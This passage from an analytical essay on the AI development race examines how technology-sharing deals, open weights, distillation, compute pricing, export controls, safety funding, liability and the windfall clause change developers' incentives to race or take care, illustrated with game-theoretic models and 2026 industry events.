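A laggard that is one discovery behind won't give up because it has a good chance of winning. One that is far behind will also continue, because it expects to gain more from research than the research costs. In the example, research costs 1 per period and succeeds 40 percent of the time. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone, or 0.45 to each state if both have it, and states value each period 5 percent less than the one before. Even a laggard with no hope of winning expects to gain about 3.4 from a period of research,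 at a cost of 1.25 including accidents, so it will keep going unless the leader gives it a reason to stop.

A leader that is far ahead has little reason to share its discoveries. Keeping a discovery to itself gains the leader about 8.6 over time, while the accidents that a distant laggard then causes reduce its payoff by only about 2.7. Sharing is worthwhile only if the leader also has a real chance of being overtaken, so higher stakes can make a deal easier. In the example, losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 4 per period. If it lowered the payoff by only 1, the leader would refuse to share, however large or small its lead. But when ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out without a deal.

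Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing technology works, though in some settings only cash works. Under a cash deal, the gap grows until the leader no longer has to fear the laggard and can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before that point, and a leader that foresees the laggard's move will stop paying even earlier, so the deal can fail from the start. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race.

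These deals do not always need perfect monitoring. In one version of the model, a deal is possible even though the leader cannot see whether the laggard is secretly doing research, provided accidents are harmful enough or the breakthrough is far away. In another, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands one over at fixed intervals. This arrangement can collapse through bad luck, because the laggard cannot distinguish a leader with nothing new to hand over from one that is cheating.

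The historical model for such a deal is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it. Several states that could have built their own weapons objected to getting nothing in return. The superpowers revised the draft to require members to help one another with peaceful nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved this version in June 1968. The treaty's record is hard to judge. Some evidence suggests that states which receive civilian help become more likely to seek weapons, while joining the treaty makes a state less likely to start a weapons programme.

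An AI deal would be harder to design than a nuclear one. A country can share a reactor without sharing a bomb, but an older AI model can help whoever receives it build the next one. It is also unclear how many discoveries in the race model correspond to the seven months by which Chinese AI models trailed American ones on average. The leader must also offer something the laggard cannot get without a deal, and much of the technology already crosses borders.

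### Open weights

The strongest open-weight models now come mainly from Chinese companies that are behind the American leaders. These companies lose less of an advantage by publishing their models than a leader would, and publishing can win them users. On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American use of these models. The committees found that businesses were adopting them because they are cheap, easy to adapt and close to the frontier in performance.

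According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies run the models as they choose and have paid the Chinese developers nothing. This use hardly affects who is ahead in the race, although it may take customers from American developers.

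Anysphere's use matters more because it shows how open weights can add competitors close to the frontier. The company built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a base model from Moonshot AI, so it could offer a competitive model without training one from scratch. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

Open weights also spread dangerous abilities. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding from September 2026 that the newest open model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. Users can remove the safeguards from an open model like Zhipu's with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power. The committee also cites public reports that an attacker used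 a DeepSeek model to break into several large financial institutions in South Korea in September and October.

Releasing models openly has mixed effects on safety research. Anyone can study an open model's inner workings, which is the kind of outside scrutiny Bostrom hoped for. But a developer that finds a flaw after release cannot recall downloaded copies, and a pause by the leading labs would not remove them either.

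Chinese openness may not last. The committee says that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Because this openness can be reversed, it is the kind that Bostrom thought could not serve as a promise to share.

The committees' chairmen fear that American companies will find it hard to stop using Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing the models later could take several years and cost taxpayers billions. DoorDash, however, estimates that it would need six months to replace one model inside a larger system but could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global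 Times, quotes Chinese industry experts who called the inquiry political and said it would raise costs for American firms.

The chairmen want the United States to develop competitive open models. That would reduce dependence on China, but Chinese developers could download the models too. If the models were better than China's, releasing them would narrow the American lead.

### Distillation

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can transfer abilities even when the stronger model's developer keeps its weights and methods secret. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fake accounts and proxy networks, which disguise where a request comes from, to collect answers from American models. The National Security Agency and two other American agencies issued a joint advisory in September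 2026.

*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) suggests that companies may be able to stop developers from collecting a model's outputs directly fairly easily. It is harder to stop a developer from buying other people's conversations with the model. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models.

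The House Homeland Security Committee concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models. Chinese developers' own research may also have helped narrow the gap.

Distillation affects the leader much as forced publication after a delay would. The leader benefits from being first for a while, and then its rivals get part of the result at lower cost. This narrows the lead but spreads few safety practices, since a model's answers reveal little about the tests and monitoring behind them. The copy may also lack the original's safeguards. Stopping distillation would give American developers a longer lead, and they could use the extra time for safety work, though they would not be required to.

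### Exchange between developers

Private exchange can spread safety knowledge while revealing less about capabilities. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the members agreed to share information about flaws in their models, capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, and threats such as attempts to gain unauthorized access.

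When one member reports a flaw, the others can fix the same problem without learning much about how to build a stronger model. Reporting a dangerous capability reveals more to rivals, as a public warning does. Because the exchange is confidential, outsiders cannot easily judge how much the members share.

Three of the members want to go further. OpenAI said on September 15, 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body is modeled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, and that the labs had first wanted federal oversight. The labs hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google,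 OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

Shared standards could bring the less careful members up to the level of the others, but they could also give the largest companies a way to coordinate against smaller ones. Gan notes that the White House accord, whose signatories also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, may raise antitrust concerns for this reason.

The forum's members are all American, so what they tell one another in confidence does not reach DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu, which make many of the models that anyone can download and modify. Published safety methods can reach those companies, which is a reason for funders to favour publication whenever a method reveals little about how to make models more capable.

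## Changing how much money and computing power competitors have

Outsiders can make money or computing power scarcer for every developer, as a tax on chips would, or only for some, as export controls do. They can also pay for safety research, or offer a developer money or chips on condition that it takes more care.

### The scale of the spending

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, expects the five largest cloud companies to spend over $1 trillion on AI-related investment in 2025 and 2026, according to its *Annual Economic Report 2026*. That is more than their spare cash can cover, so some are borrowing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*, reports that AI also receives 87 percent of venture capital and accounts for nearly half of new investment-grade bonds.

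Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. AP reported that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's October prospectus, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its cash on hand at $131 billion.

Computing power is growing quickly too. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024.

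Competition explains part of this spending. Suppose three firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total investment. If two firms invest 22 each, the third does best by investing about 22. Together they spend about two-thirds of the prize's value, though the prize would be just as large if each had spent 1.

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026, a BIS working paper) studies a fuller version in which investment also produces something useful and firms compete for a few dominant positions. Using company accounts and disclosed deals, it estimates that firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, or about three times where demand responds less to price. A limit on every developer's spending might therefore do society little economic harm, even before counting any gain in safety. But the paper is about wasted capital, and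 an economically efficient pace could still be too fast to be safe.

The same overspending could also cause funding to fall suddenly. Firms commit money early to gain a head start, and they often borrow it. They also use circular financing, in which chipmakers and cloud companies buy stakes in AI labs that then promise to buy chips or computing power. In BIS's adverse scenario, AI turns out half as productive as hoped and some of the financing unwinds, which could leave the sector with less revenue than it spent.

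A bust would reduce every developer's resources at once, but it would be a poor substitute for a planned limit. *The AI investment race* predicts that struggling firms would sell their specialized hardware at fire-sale prices. Surviving or new developers could then buy that computing power.

### More resources for every developer

A developer with more resources could spend more on both speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Above that size, firms expect to lose by achieving AGI. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms.

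A simplified race with invented numbers shows why the effect changes sign. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. The chance that a firm's AGI causes a disaster equals the share it spends on speed, so spending 25 percent on speed creates a 25 percent risk. The first firm to reach AGI gains 100 if the AGI is safe, and every firm loses 100 in a disaster. Firms discount the future at 5 percent a year.

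At first, a firm that spent everything on speed would take four years on average to reach AGI. An outsider then quadruples every firm's resources, which cuts that average to one year. The table shows the Nash equilibrium before and after the change.

| Firms | Expected value of AGI to each firm, before | Risk of disaster before (%) | Risk after (%) | Average years to AGI before | Years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
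| 1 | 65 | 17.4 | 11.6 | 23 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 17 | 22.1 | 20.8 | 9.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | −14 | 28.0 | 28.4 | 2.9 | 0.7 |

With three firms, each has a 25 percent chance of winning safely (a third of 75 percent) and a 25 percent chance of suffering a disaster. The expected gain and loss cancel, so AGI is worth nothing to a firm on average, and extra resources leave the risk unchanged.

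A firm deciding whether to speed up compares the value of reaching AGI now with the value of letting the race continue. With two firms, continuing has a positive expected value. Extra resources raise that value because the payoff comes sooner, so each firm has less reason to hurry and spends a larger share on safety. With five firms, continuing has a negative expected value because a firm gains nothing if a rival wins and loses 100 in a disaster. Extra resources make that expected loss come sooner, so each firm tries harder to win first.

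In this example, the critical number of firms is two plus the ratio of the prize to the loss from a disaster. If firms thought a disaster was ten times as bad as winning was good, the critical number would be 2.1. Extra resources would then reduce the risk only if there were one or two firms.

The harm above the critical number is small in this example, less than half a percentage point with five firms, but that depends on the invented numbers. The risk also covers only what the winning firm's AGI does when it arrives. Earlier arrival gives outside researchers and governments less time to prepare, which could outweigh a small gain in the firms' care.

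### Making computing power more expensive

Computing power could become more expensive if a government taxed it or a supplier with few rivals raised its price. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study how this would affect two developers that split their computing power between performance, which raises a developer's chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster. The effect depends on the safety tax, which is the extra cost of building an AI system that shares human values instead of an equally capable one that does not.

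In the model, a developer's performance is

p = B × X_p^β,

where X_p is the computing power it spends on performance. The odds that it avoids a disaster are

s = A × X_s^α ÷ p^θ,

where X_s is the computing power it spends on safety. The constants A and B measure how productive the two kinds of work are, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. The last constant, θ, measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable. A high θ means a heavy safety tax.

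If computing power becomes cheaper and a developer buys c times as much for both uses, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by c^(α − θβ). If θ is greater than α/β, the exponent is negative and buying more computing power makes the developer more dangerous. Developers may also change how they split their computing power, so Jensen and colleagues compute the equilibrium. They find the same threshold for identical developers, so higher prices improve safety only if θ is greater than α/β.

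Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is θ = 1, and a developer starts with a 25 percent chance of causing a disaster. If it doubles the resources it puts into both uses, its risk falls to 22 percent when θ is 0.5, stays the same when θ is 1 and rises to 32 percent when θ is 2.

The safety tax may be light where customers insist on safety, as buyers of self-driving cars probably would. Jensen and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew. But a chatbot that avoids harmful answers is much easier to build than a system that stays under control when it is more capable than its developers. Jensen and colleagues think a heavy safety tax is probably more likely. If so, expensive computing power would be preferable.

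### What developers give up when chips are scarce

Developers may not respond to a shortage of computing power by doing less research. In Gan's model, the three racing labs use 45 percent of their computing power to serve customers. If every lab had half as many chips, they could make up most of the loss by using less computing power for customers.

Gan's equations imply that the labs would raise the research share from 50 to 95 percent. The race would then take 18.3 months instead of 18, and the chance of disaster would fall only from 75 to about 74 percent. Even if the labs lost three-quarters of their chips, the race would take about 22 months and the chance of disaster would still be about 65 percent.

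These figures are based on the assumption that safety work depends on what share of the chips it gets, not how many, so the shortage does not slow it. They also leave out the money labs earn from customers. A real lab that neglected its customers would struggle to pay for its chips, so a shortage would probably slow research more than these figures suggest.

A rule that directly limits every competitor's research closes this loophole. In Gan's model, the best such rule that delays the end of the race by at most 12 months limits research to 7.7 percent of computing power. The race then takes 30 months, and the risk falls to 47 percent.

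### Helping one developer

A funder may prefer to support one developer instead of changing conditions for all. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough discount on computing power for one developer can bring the risk of disaster close to zero. The developer's rival can no longer compete, so the developer can stop focusing on performance and use its cheap computing power for safety.

A smaller discount can increase the danger when the safety tax is high, because the favored developer still faces a rival and buys more computing power for performance as well as for safety. Even the large discount works only if developers want performance mainly to win. A developer that wanted advanced AI as soon as possible for its own sake might keep hurrying even without a rival. An outsider who provided the large discount would also be giving one company the kind of dominance that defenders of competition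 fear.

If only a moderate discount is available, it matters who gets it. Jensen and colleagues consider two developers, one twice as productive as the other at improving performance, and let an outsider halve the price for one or both. When the safety tax is low and either developer can cause a disaster, helping the weaker one is better, because both are willing to invest in safety and a wider gap would push the weaker one to cut corners. When the safety tax is fairly high, helping the stronger one is better, because a longer lead relieves some of the pressure on it. When the tax is higher still, helping neither is best.

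Helping the more careful developer doesn't always make the race safer. Suppose only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer thinks safety is harder to achieve than the other does. Helping the more worried developer is better if their beliefs differ enough, but it can make a disaster more likely if they differ only a little.

The developers may instead agree on how hard safety is but differ in how much they would lose in a disaster. It is then often better to help the developer with less to lose, because a comfortable lead gives it less reason to take risks, and the other developer will not cut safety much even when it falls behind. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by computer at many settings of the model but did not prove them in general.

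These results are a warning to funders who choose a company because it seems somewhat more careful than its rivals. Their money also helps that company compete, and the rivals may respond by taking less care.

### Chip export controls

Export controls reduce computing power for only some competitors. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, with some exceptions, such as Nvidia's H200.

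In Jensen and colleagues' model, raising the price slightly for one of two identical developers changes safety in the same direction as raising it for both, but by half as much. A mild export control would therefore reduce the risk between equal rivals if the safety tax were heavy and increase it if the tax were light. Tighter controls also widen the gap between the two sides, which gives the leader more time for safety but can push the laggard to cut corners.

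Controls are easier to enforce because chipmaking is concentrated, but their results are hard to judge. Chinese models lag by an average of seven months, which is consistent with controls slowing China down. But the gap could also come from differences in money, data or experience, and nobody can observe how large it would have been without controls.

China also has ways around a shortage of American chips, including distillation and using its own chips, as Meituan did. A ban gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, so it may weaken American suppliers' influence over time.

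Controls also don't make the leader spend its extra time on safety. In September 2026, after nearly four years of controls, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios. If fear of China prevents a pause, controls that reliably kept China behind should weaken the case for speed. Bessent's argument is also an obstacle to any plan to reduce resources for American developers alone.

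### Paying for safety research

Public money for AI safety is tiny compared with investment in AI. IFP, an American think tank, recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models. The five cloud companies spend that much on AI about every hour and a half. The recommended budget is for one agency and doesn't cover the whole field of AI safety.

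Labs' own spending is larger but harder to measure, and Gan's figure of 5 percent of computing power for safety is an assumption. Five percent of Anthropic's $800 billion in commitments would be $40 billion. Raising the share to 25 percent would take another $160 billion, far more than charities or a small public agency could provide. The labs themselves would have to provide it, by choice or under legal pressure.

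Extra safety work would reduce the risk by less than it would if the labs kept the same speed, because they would respond by racing faster. In Gan's model, once safety work has made AI less dangerous, a month's delay removes less danger at any given speed. The reduction is then too small for the labs to accept the delay, so they speed up.

The first change in the table raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent. The others keep the share at 5 percent but make safety research more productive. The 46 percent in the second row is calculated from Gan's equations.

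| Change | Risk if research stayed at 50% of computing power (%) | Research share after labs respond (%) | Risk after labs respond (%) | Part of the safety gain lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 50 | 75 | – |
| A quarter of computing power goes to safety | 46 | 75 | 54 | 26 |
| Safety research is 1.25 times as productive | 63 | 61 | 66 | 26 |
| Safety research is 1.5 times as productive | 51 | 78 | 59 | 34 |
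| Safety research is twice as productive | 32 | 95 | 44 | 29 |

In the second row, the labs stop at 75 percent only because nothing is left for customers. Five times as much computing power for safety makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast, because Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half has diminishing returns.

Safety research is still worth funding in this model, since labs lose only about a quarter to a third of its benefit by racing faster. If safety research were a quarter less productive than in the baseline, the labs would put 95 percent of their computing power into research, and the risk would rise to 89 percent. But no amount of safety work in the table lowers the risk as much as a common rule on speed. Such a rule would bring the risk down to 4 percent with a quarter of computing power going to safety.

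An outside funder who cannot pay for the computing power can still support research that makes everyone's safety work more productive. In Jensen and colleagues' model, research that made capable systems easier to control would also reduce the safety tax. If that research brought θ below α/β, cheaper computing power would reduce the risk of disaster instead of raising it.

### Money with conditions

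Chips are useful for both safety and performance, so a general subsidy supports both. In the earlier example with a heavy safety tax (θ = 2), doubling a developer's computing power for both uses raised its risk from 25 to 32 percent. Doubling only the computing power for safety would lower the risk to 19 percent if the developer's performance stayed the same.

A condition that extra computing power be used only for safety is hard to make effective. Suppose a developer plans to use 100 of its own chips for safety, and a government gives it 50 more that it may use only for safety. The developer can move 50 of its own chips to performance and still have 100 working on safety. It has obeyed the condition, but the gift has increased its work on performance instead of safety.

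A better condition would therefore cover all the developer's safety work, including the work it funds itself, and an inspector would need access to the developer's records. The condition should probably also cover speed, because in Gan's model, labs that put a quarter of their computing power into safety still respond by doing more capability research. Jensen and colleagues leave open how to design a contract that gives a discount in return for a promised level of safety.

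The economist Naudé, who has modeled the race for AGI with a co-author, recommends taxing AI and using public procurement, in which the government pays developers for AI it wants. These measures would reduce the payoff from winning, raise the amount of research needed to compete and encourage cooperation. Unlike a tax, which can apply to every developer in a country, a procurement contract binds only the companies that choose to sign it.

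Jensen and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Han and colleagues compared taxes on unsafe development with subsidies for safe development. Both reduced risk under some conditions, but only the taxes could lead to overregulation and hold back useful innovation.

A safety condition on funding or computing power is strongest when the developer cannot easily get the same thing elsewhere. A company with $131 billion in cash can turn down a grant, but it cannot easily replace the supplier of its most advanced chips. Chip suppliers are therefore better placed than most funders to demand safety in return, but they may not want to, because they sell more chips when development is faster.

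### Pressure from investors

Investors have some power over developers because most developers can't pay for the race on their own. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power are about six times its cash on hand. In mid-2026, Semafor wrote that OpenAI was reportedly considering delaying its share offering, partly because it was unsure investors would be eager to buy. But these investors were worried about returns, and a company can respond to that worry by promising faster progress.

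Shareholders have little formal control over Anthropic. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company formed by Anthropic's founders holds a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose members are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated mission and the people it affects against shareholders' profits.

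These arrangements make it harder for shareholders to demand that Anthropic sacrifice safety for profit, and equally hard for them to make it slow down. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow frontier AI development on its own. Its main business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Investors who bought shares knowing this are unlikely to demand a slower pace.

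Anthropic also depends less on investors than its commitments suggest. According to Mowshowitz, it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026.

Lenders could have more influence than shareholders over developers that borrow repeatedly, because they can attach conditions to each new loan. A single lender that demanded safety audits or slower development might lose the business to another lender. If all the large lenders set the same conditions, those conditions would work more like a common rule, though developers with enough cash of their own could still avoid them by not borrowing.

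## Changing what the winner gains

A competitor hurries because it would be better off winning than losing. Outsiders can narrow that gap by making an early lead less valuable or by sharing out the winner's gains. They can also make the winner pay for the danger it creates.

### How much an early lead counts

In Gan's model of three labs, the incentive to race depends on the size of the prize and on contest sensitivity, which is how much arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning. If sensitivity is zero, the winner is random, and if it is very high, the first lab to arrive almost certainly wins. The baseline is in between, as in a market where customers can still switch to a later model.

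| Contest sensitivity | A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by | Computing power for research (%) | Length of the race (months) | Chance of disaster (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 1.6 | 8 | 29.4 | 49 |
| Baseline | 2.5 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Twice the baseline | 6.1 | 95 | 14.6 | 81 |

Doubling the sensitivity adds only six percentage points because the labs run out of computing power to move into research.

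Halving the prize's share of the industry's total gains has the same effect as halving the sensitivity, because labs respond to the product of the two. But the share falls more slowly than the prize itself. In the baseline, the prize is worth three times each lab's other business and makes up half of the total gains. Reducing that share to a quarter would require cutting the prize by two-thirds.

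A government could try to lower the sensitivity by making it easier for customers to change suppliers, or by splitting its own contracts among several developers. Neither would help much if the winner stood to gain military dominance.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest

The labs in Gan's model also race because each takes into account only a third of the danger it adds (the hazard externality). Removing either the contest or this externality greatly lowers the risk, but the share of the reduction attributed to the contest depends on which is removed first.

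| | Contest present | Contest removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Each lab counts a third of the danger it adds** | 75% | 12% |
| **Each lab counts all of the danger it adds** | 33% | 6% |

Removing both the contest and the hazard externality lowers the chance of disaster by 69 percentage points. If the contest is removed first, its removal accounts for 63 of those points, or 91 percent. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent.

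The order matters because the causes multiply each other. A lab that counted all the danger it adds would accept a month's delay if it cut cumulative hazard by 2.75 percent, of which 0.25 is due to impatience and 2.5 to the contest. A lab that counts only a third of the danger would need a cut three times as large, about 8.3 percent. Without the contest, ignoring the other two thirds would triple only the 0.25 due to impatience.

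The contest matters less when AI is less dangerous. If racing at full speed carried a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, removing the contest would account for 69 percent of the reduction if done before removing the externality, and 20 percent if done after. Prize-sharing addresses the contest and liability addresses the externality, so their relative value depends on how dangerous the technology is and which of them is already in place.

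### When two states would rather pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies two states that each either race to superintelligence or pause to make their AI completely safe. If a racing state wins, its AI causes a disaster 15 percent of the time, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose C in a disaster, and C can be larger than 1.

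If both states make the same choice, the leader's odds of winning are exp(Δ/σ) to 1, where Δ is its lead and σ is technological uncertainty. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds by b = exp(0.15/σ).

Suppose the states are equally capable, W is 1, σ is 0.1 and a disaster is twice as bad as winning is good (C = 2). If both states pause, each expects a payoff of 0.5. A state that races alone wins 82 percent of the time and expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 2) = 0.45, so it does better to pause too. But if its rival races, it expects −0.06 from pausing and 0.125 from racing. This is a coordination game, because each state does best by matching the other's choice.

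In general, let q be the chance that the rival would win if both made the same choice. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ qW(1 − 1/b)/0.15 − 1,

and to pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ 0.85qW(b − 1)/0.15 − 1.

The table gives these thresholds for three different leads, with W and σ unchanged.

| Lead | Leader pauses if laggard pauses | Leader pauses even if laggard races | Laggard pauses if leader pauses | Laggard pauses even if leader races | Outcome when C = 2 |
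|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 8.86 | 1.59 | 8.86 | Both pause or both race |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 4.31 | 2.79 | 13.4 | Both race |
| 0.2 | Always | 1.35 | 3.56 | 16.4 | Leader pauses, laggard races |

A small lead can end a moratorium that evenly matched states could have kept. The laggard gains more by racing because it would probably lose otherwise, and the leader then has to race too. With a larger lead, the leader can take full precautions whatever the laggard does, but the laggard still tries to overtake.

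Lowering the winner's advantage makes it easier for both states to pause. When the states are equal, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers them to 0.76 and 2.16. A higher σ only makes speed and leads matter less, much like a lower contest sensitivity. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always wins in their formulas.

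A pause in this model is also milder than a real moratorium, because one of the pausing states still wins. Suppose instead that a pausing state never builds superintelligence, and that a world without it is worth 0. A state that races alone then has an expected payoff of 0.85 − 0.15C, so it prefers to pause only if C is at least 5.67. Under these assumptions, states would have to fear a disaster considerably more for a moratorium to hold.

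### When a shared disaster does not deter

The thresholds above assume that a state will hold back if the possible disaster is bad enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a race in which no disaster, however bad, has that effect. The first of two competitors to deploy AGI pays a cost I and, if the AI is safe, gains V. The AI is safe with probability π, and if it is unsafe, both competitors lose D.

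Suppose that π is 0.5, I is 10 and D is 100. A competitor that expects its rival to deploy compares a payoff of 0.5V − 50 − 10 from deploying first with −50 from waiting. The expected loss of 50 cancels, so the competitor deploys if V exceeds 20. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds 120. The paper calls the range from 20 to 120 the suicide region, because competitors there deploy even though they expect a net loss. If D doubles, the region extends from 20 to 220.

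Distrust makes this worse. If a competitor thinks its own AI has a 50 percent chance of being safe but its rival's has only 45 percent, its expected loss from waiting rises from 50 to 55, and it deploys once V exceeds 10. A larger D would make it deploy at an even lower V.

Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state can avoid war by not striking first. The damage from war is then a reason only against striking first, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

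High shared risk also restrains competitors in Fudenberg and Koh's September model. A leader that slows to the pace of safety knowledge removes the danger until its rival overtakes it. If the danger is high enough, this safe period is worth more to the leader than the lead it gives up, even if the rival never slows down.

The results differ because the suicide-region model assumes that a competitor's restraint cannot reduce the danger. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability ρ if the competitor waits, and that otherwise nobody deploys and both get 0. The competitor then deploys only if V exceeds

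(I + (1 − ρ)(1 − π)D)/π.

With the numbers above, the threshold is 20 when the rival is certain to deploy, 30 when ρ is 0.9 and 70 when ρ is 0.5. If D were 1,000, the threshold would be 120 at a ρ of 0.9. Even a small chance that restraint will work therefore makes the threshold depend on the size of the disaster.

### Making the winner liable

Liability prevents the cancellation because only the competitor that deploys has to pay. If it owes X when its AI causes a disaster, it deploys once V exceeds (10 + 0.5X)/0.5. An X of 100 raises the threshold from 20 to 120, which eliminates the suicide region. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* recommends setting X at 2D, or 200, to cover the loss to both competitors. This raises the threshold to 220, the point at which deployment is worthwhile for the two competitors together.

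No court could collect after a disaster that ended civilization. The paper therefore proposes that developers deposit the money with an independent custodian beforehand, and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification, whether or not any harm follows. Because a developer that deploys without certification is sure to lose the deposit, the deposit can be smaller than a liability that applies only after a disaster. In the example, a deposit of 100 would deter as much as a liability of 200 that the developer would pay half the time.

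Even so, no developer could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe. Liability is more practical for severe accidents that society would survive. A partial deposit still raises the threshold, but a developer that expects to dominate the world may accept losing it. A state in the race may have no higher authority to demand a deposit.

Some experimental evidence suggests that penalties alone have limited effect. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, an unsafe choice put only the player who made it at risk of a setback, much as liability would. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often players chose the unsafe option. A company with billions at stake and lawyers to advise it might respond more carefully than volunteers in a short game.

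### The windfall clause

In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The share given away would rise as a company's profits grew relative to gross world product, the output of the world economy.

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this band given away |
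|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1–1% | 1% |
| 1–10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Under the clause, a company that earned $5 trillion in a $268 trillion world economy would give away $488 billion, or about 10 percent of its profits. The expected cost is much lower because such profits are unlikely. If the company has a 1 percent chance of reaching them by 2060, O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the cost at about $650 million in present value, some 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They saw the clause as a way to spread the benefits of AI and help people who lose their jobs. Unlike most taxes, it could pay out across borders, and it needs only the companies' consent.

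Bova and colleagues added the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model and found that it could also make the race safer. When the winner gives more away, losing is less of a disadvantage, which has the same effect as lower enmity. The table shows results from their formulas for two firms that know each other's capabilities, with e = 0.5 and µ = 2. Both firms value donated money 60 percent as much as money the winner keeps.

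| Share of the winner's gains pledged | Chance of disaster (%) | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9 | 0.578 |
| 10% | 21.6 | 0.576 |
| 50% | 14.8 | 0.575 |
| 90% | 3.9 | 0.591 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.600 |

A pledge of 90 or 100 percent makes both firms better off, but a pledge of 10 or 50 percent costs them slightly more than the added safety is worth. The 10 percent pledge in O'Keefe and colleagues' example would barely affect the race. Firms have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. With e and µ both at 1, they would accept a full pledge even if they valued donated money only 17 percent as much as money they kept.

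Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has joined, so that firms don't wait for others to sign. This protects signatories from being undercut, but it also lets a single competitor block the clause by refusing to join.

### Making the promise hold

Bova and colleagues argue that firms would seldom want to leave the clause after learning who was ahead. Their formulas do not support this for a full pledge in the race above. A leader that keeps the pledge gets 0.6, but in 72 percent of races its lead would let it win at a safety level above 0.6, so it would do better without the clause. In the more dangerous race, with donations again valued at 60 percent, the figure is only 16 percent.

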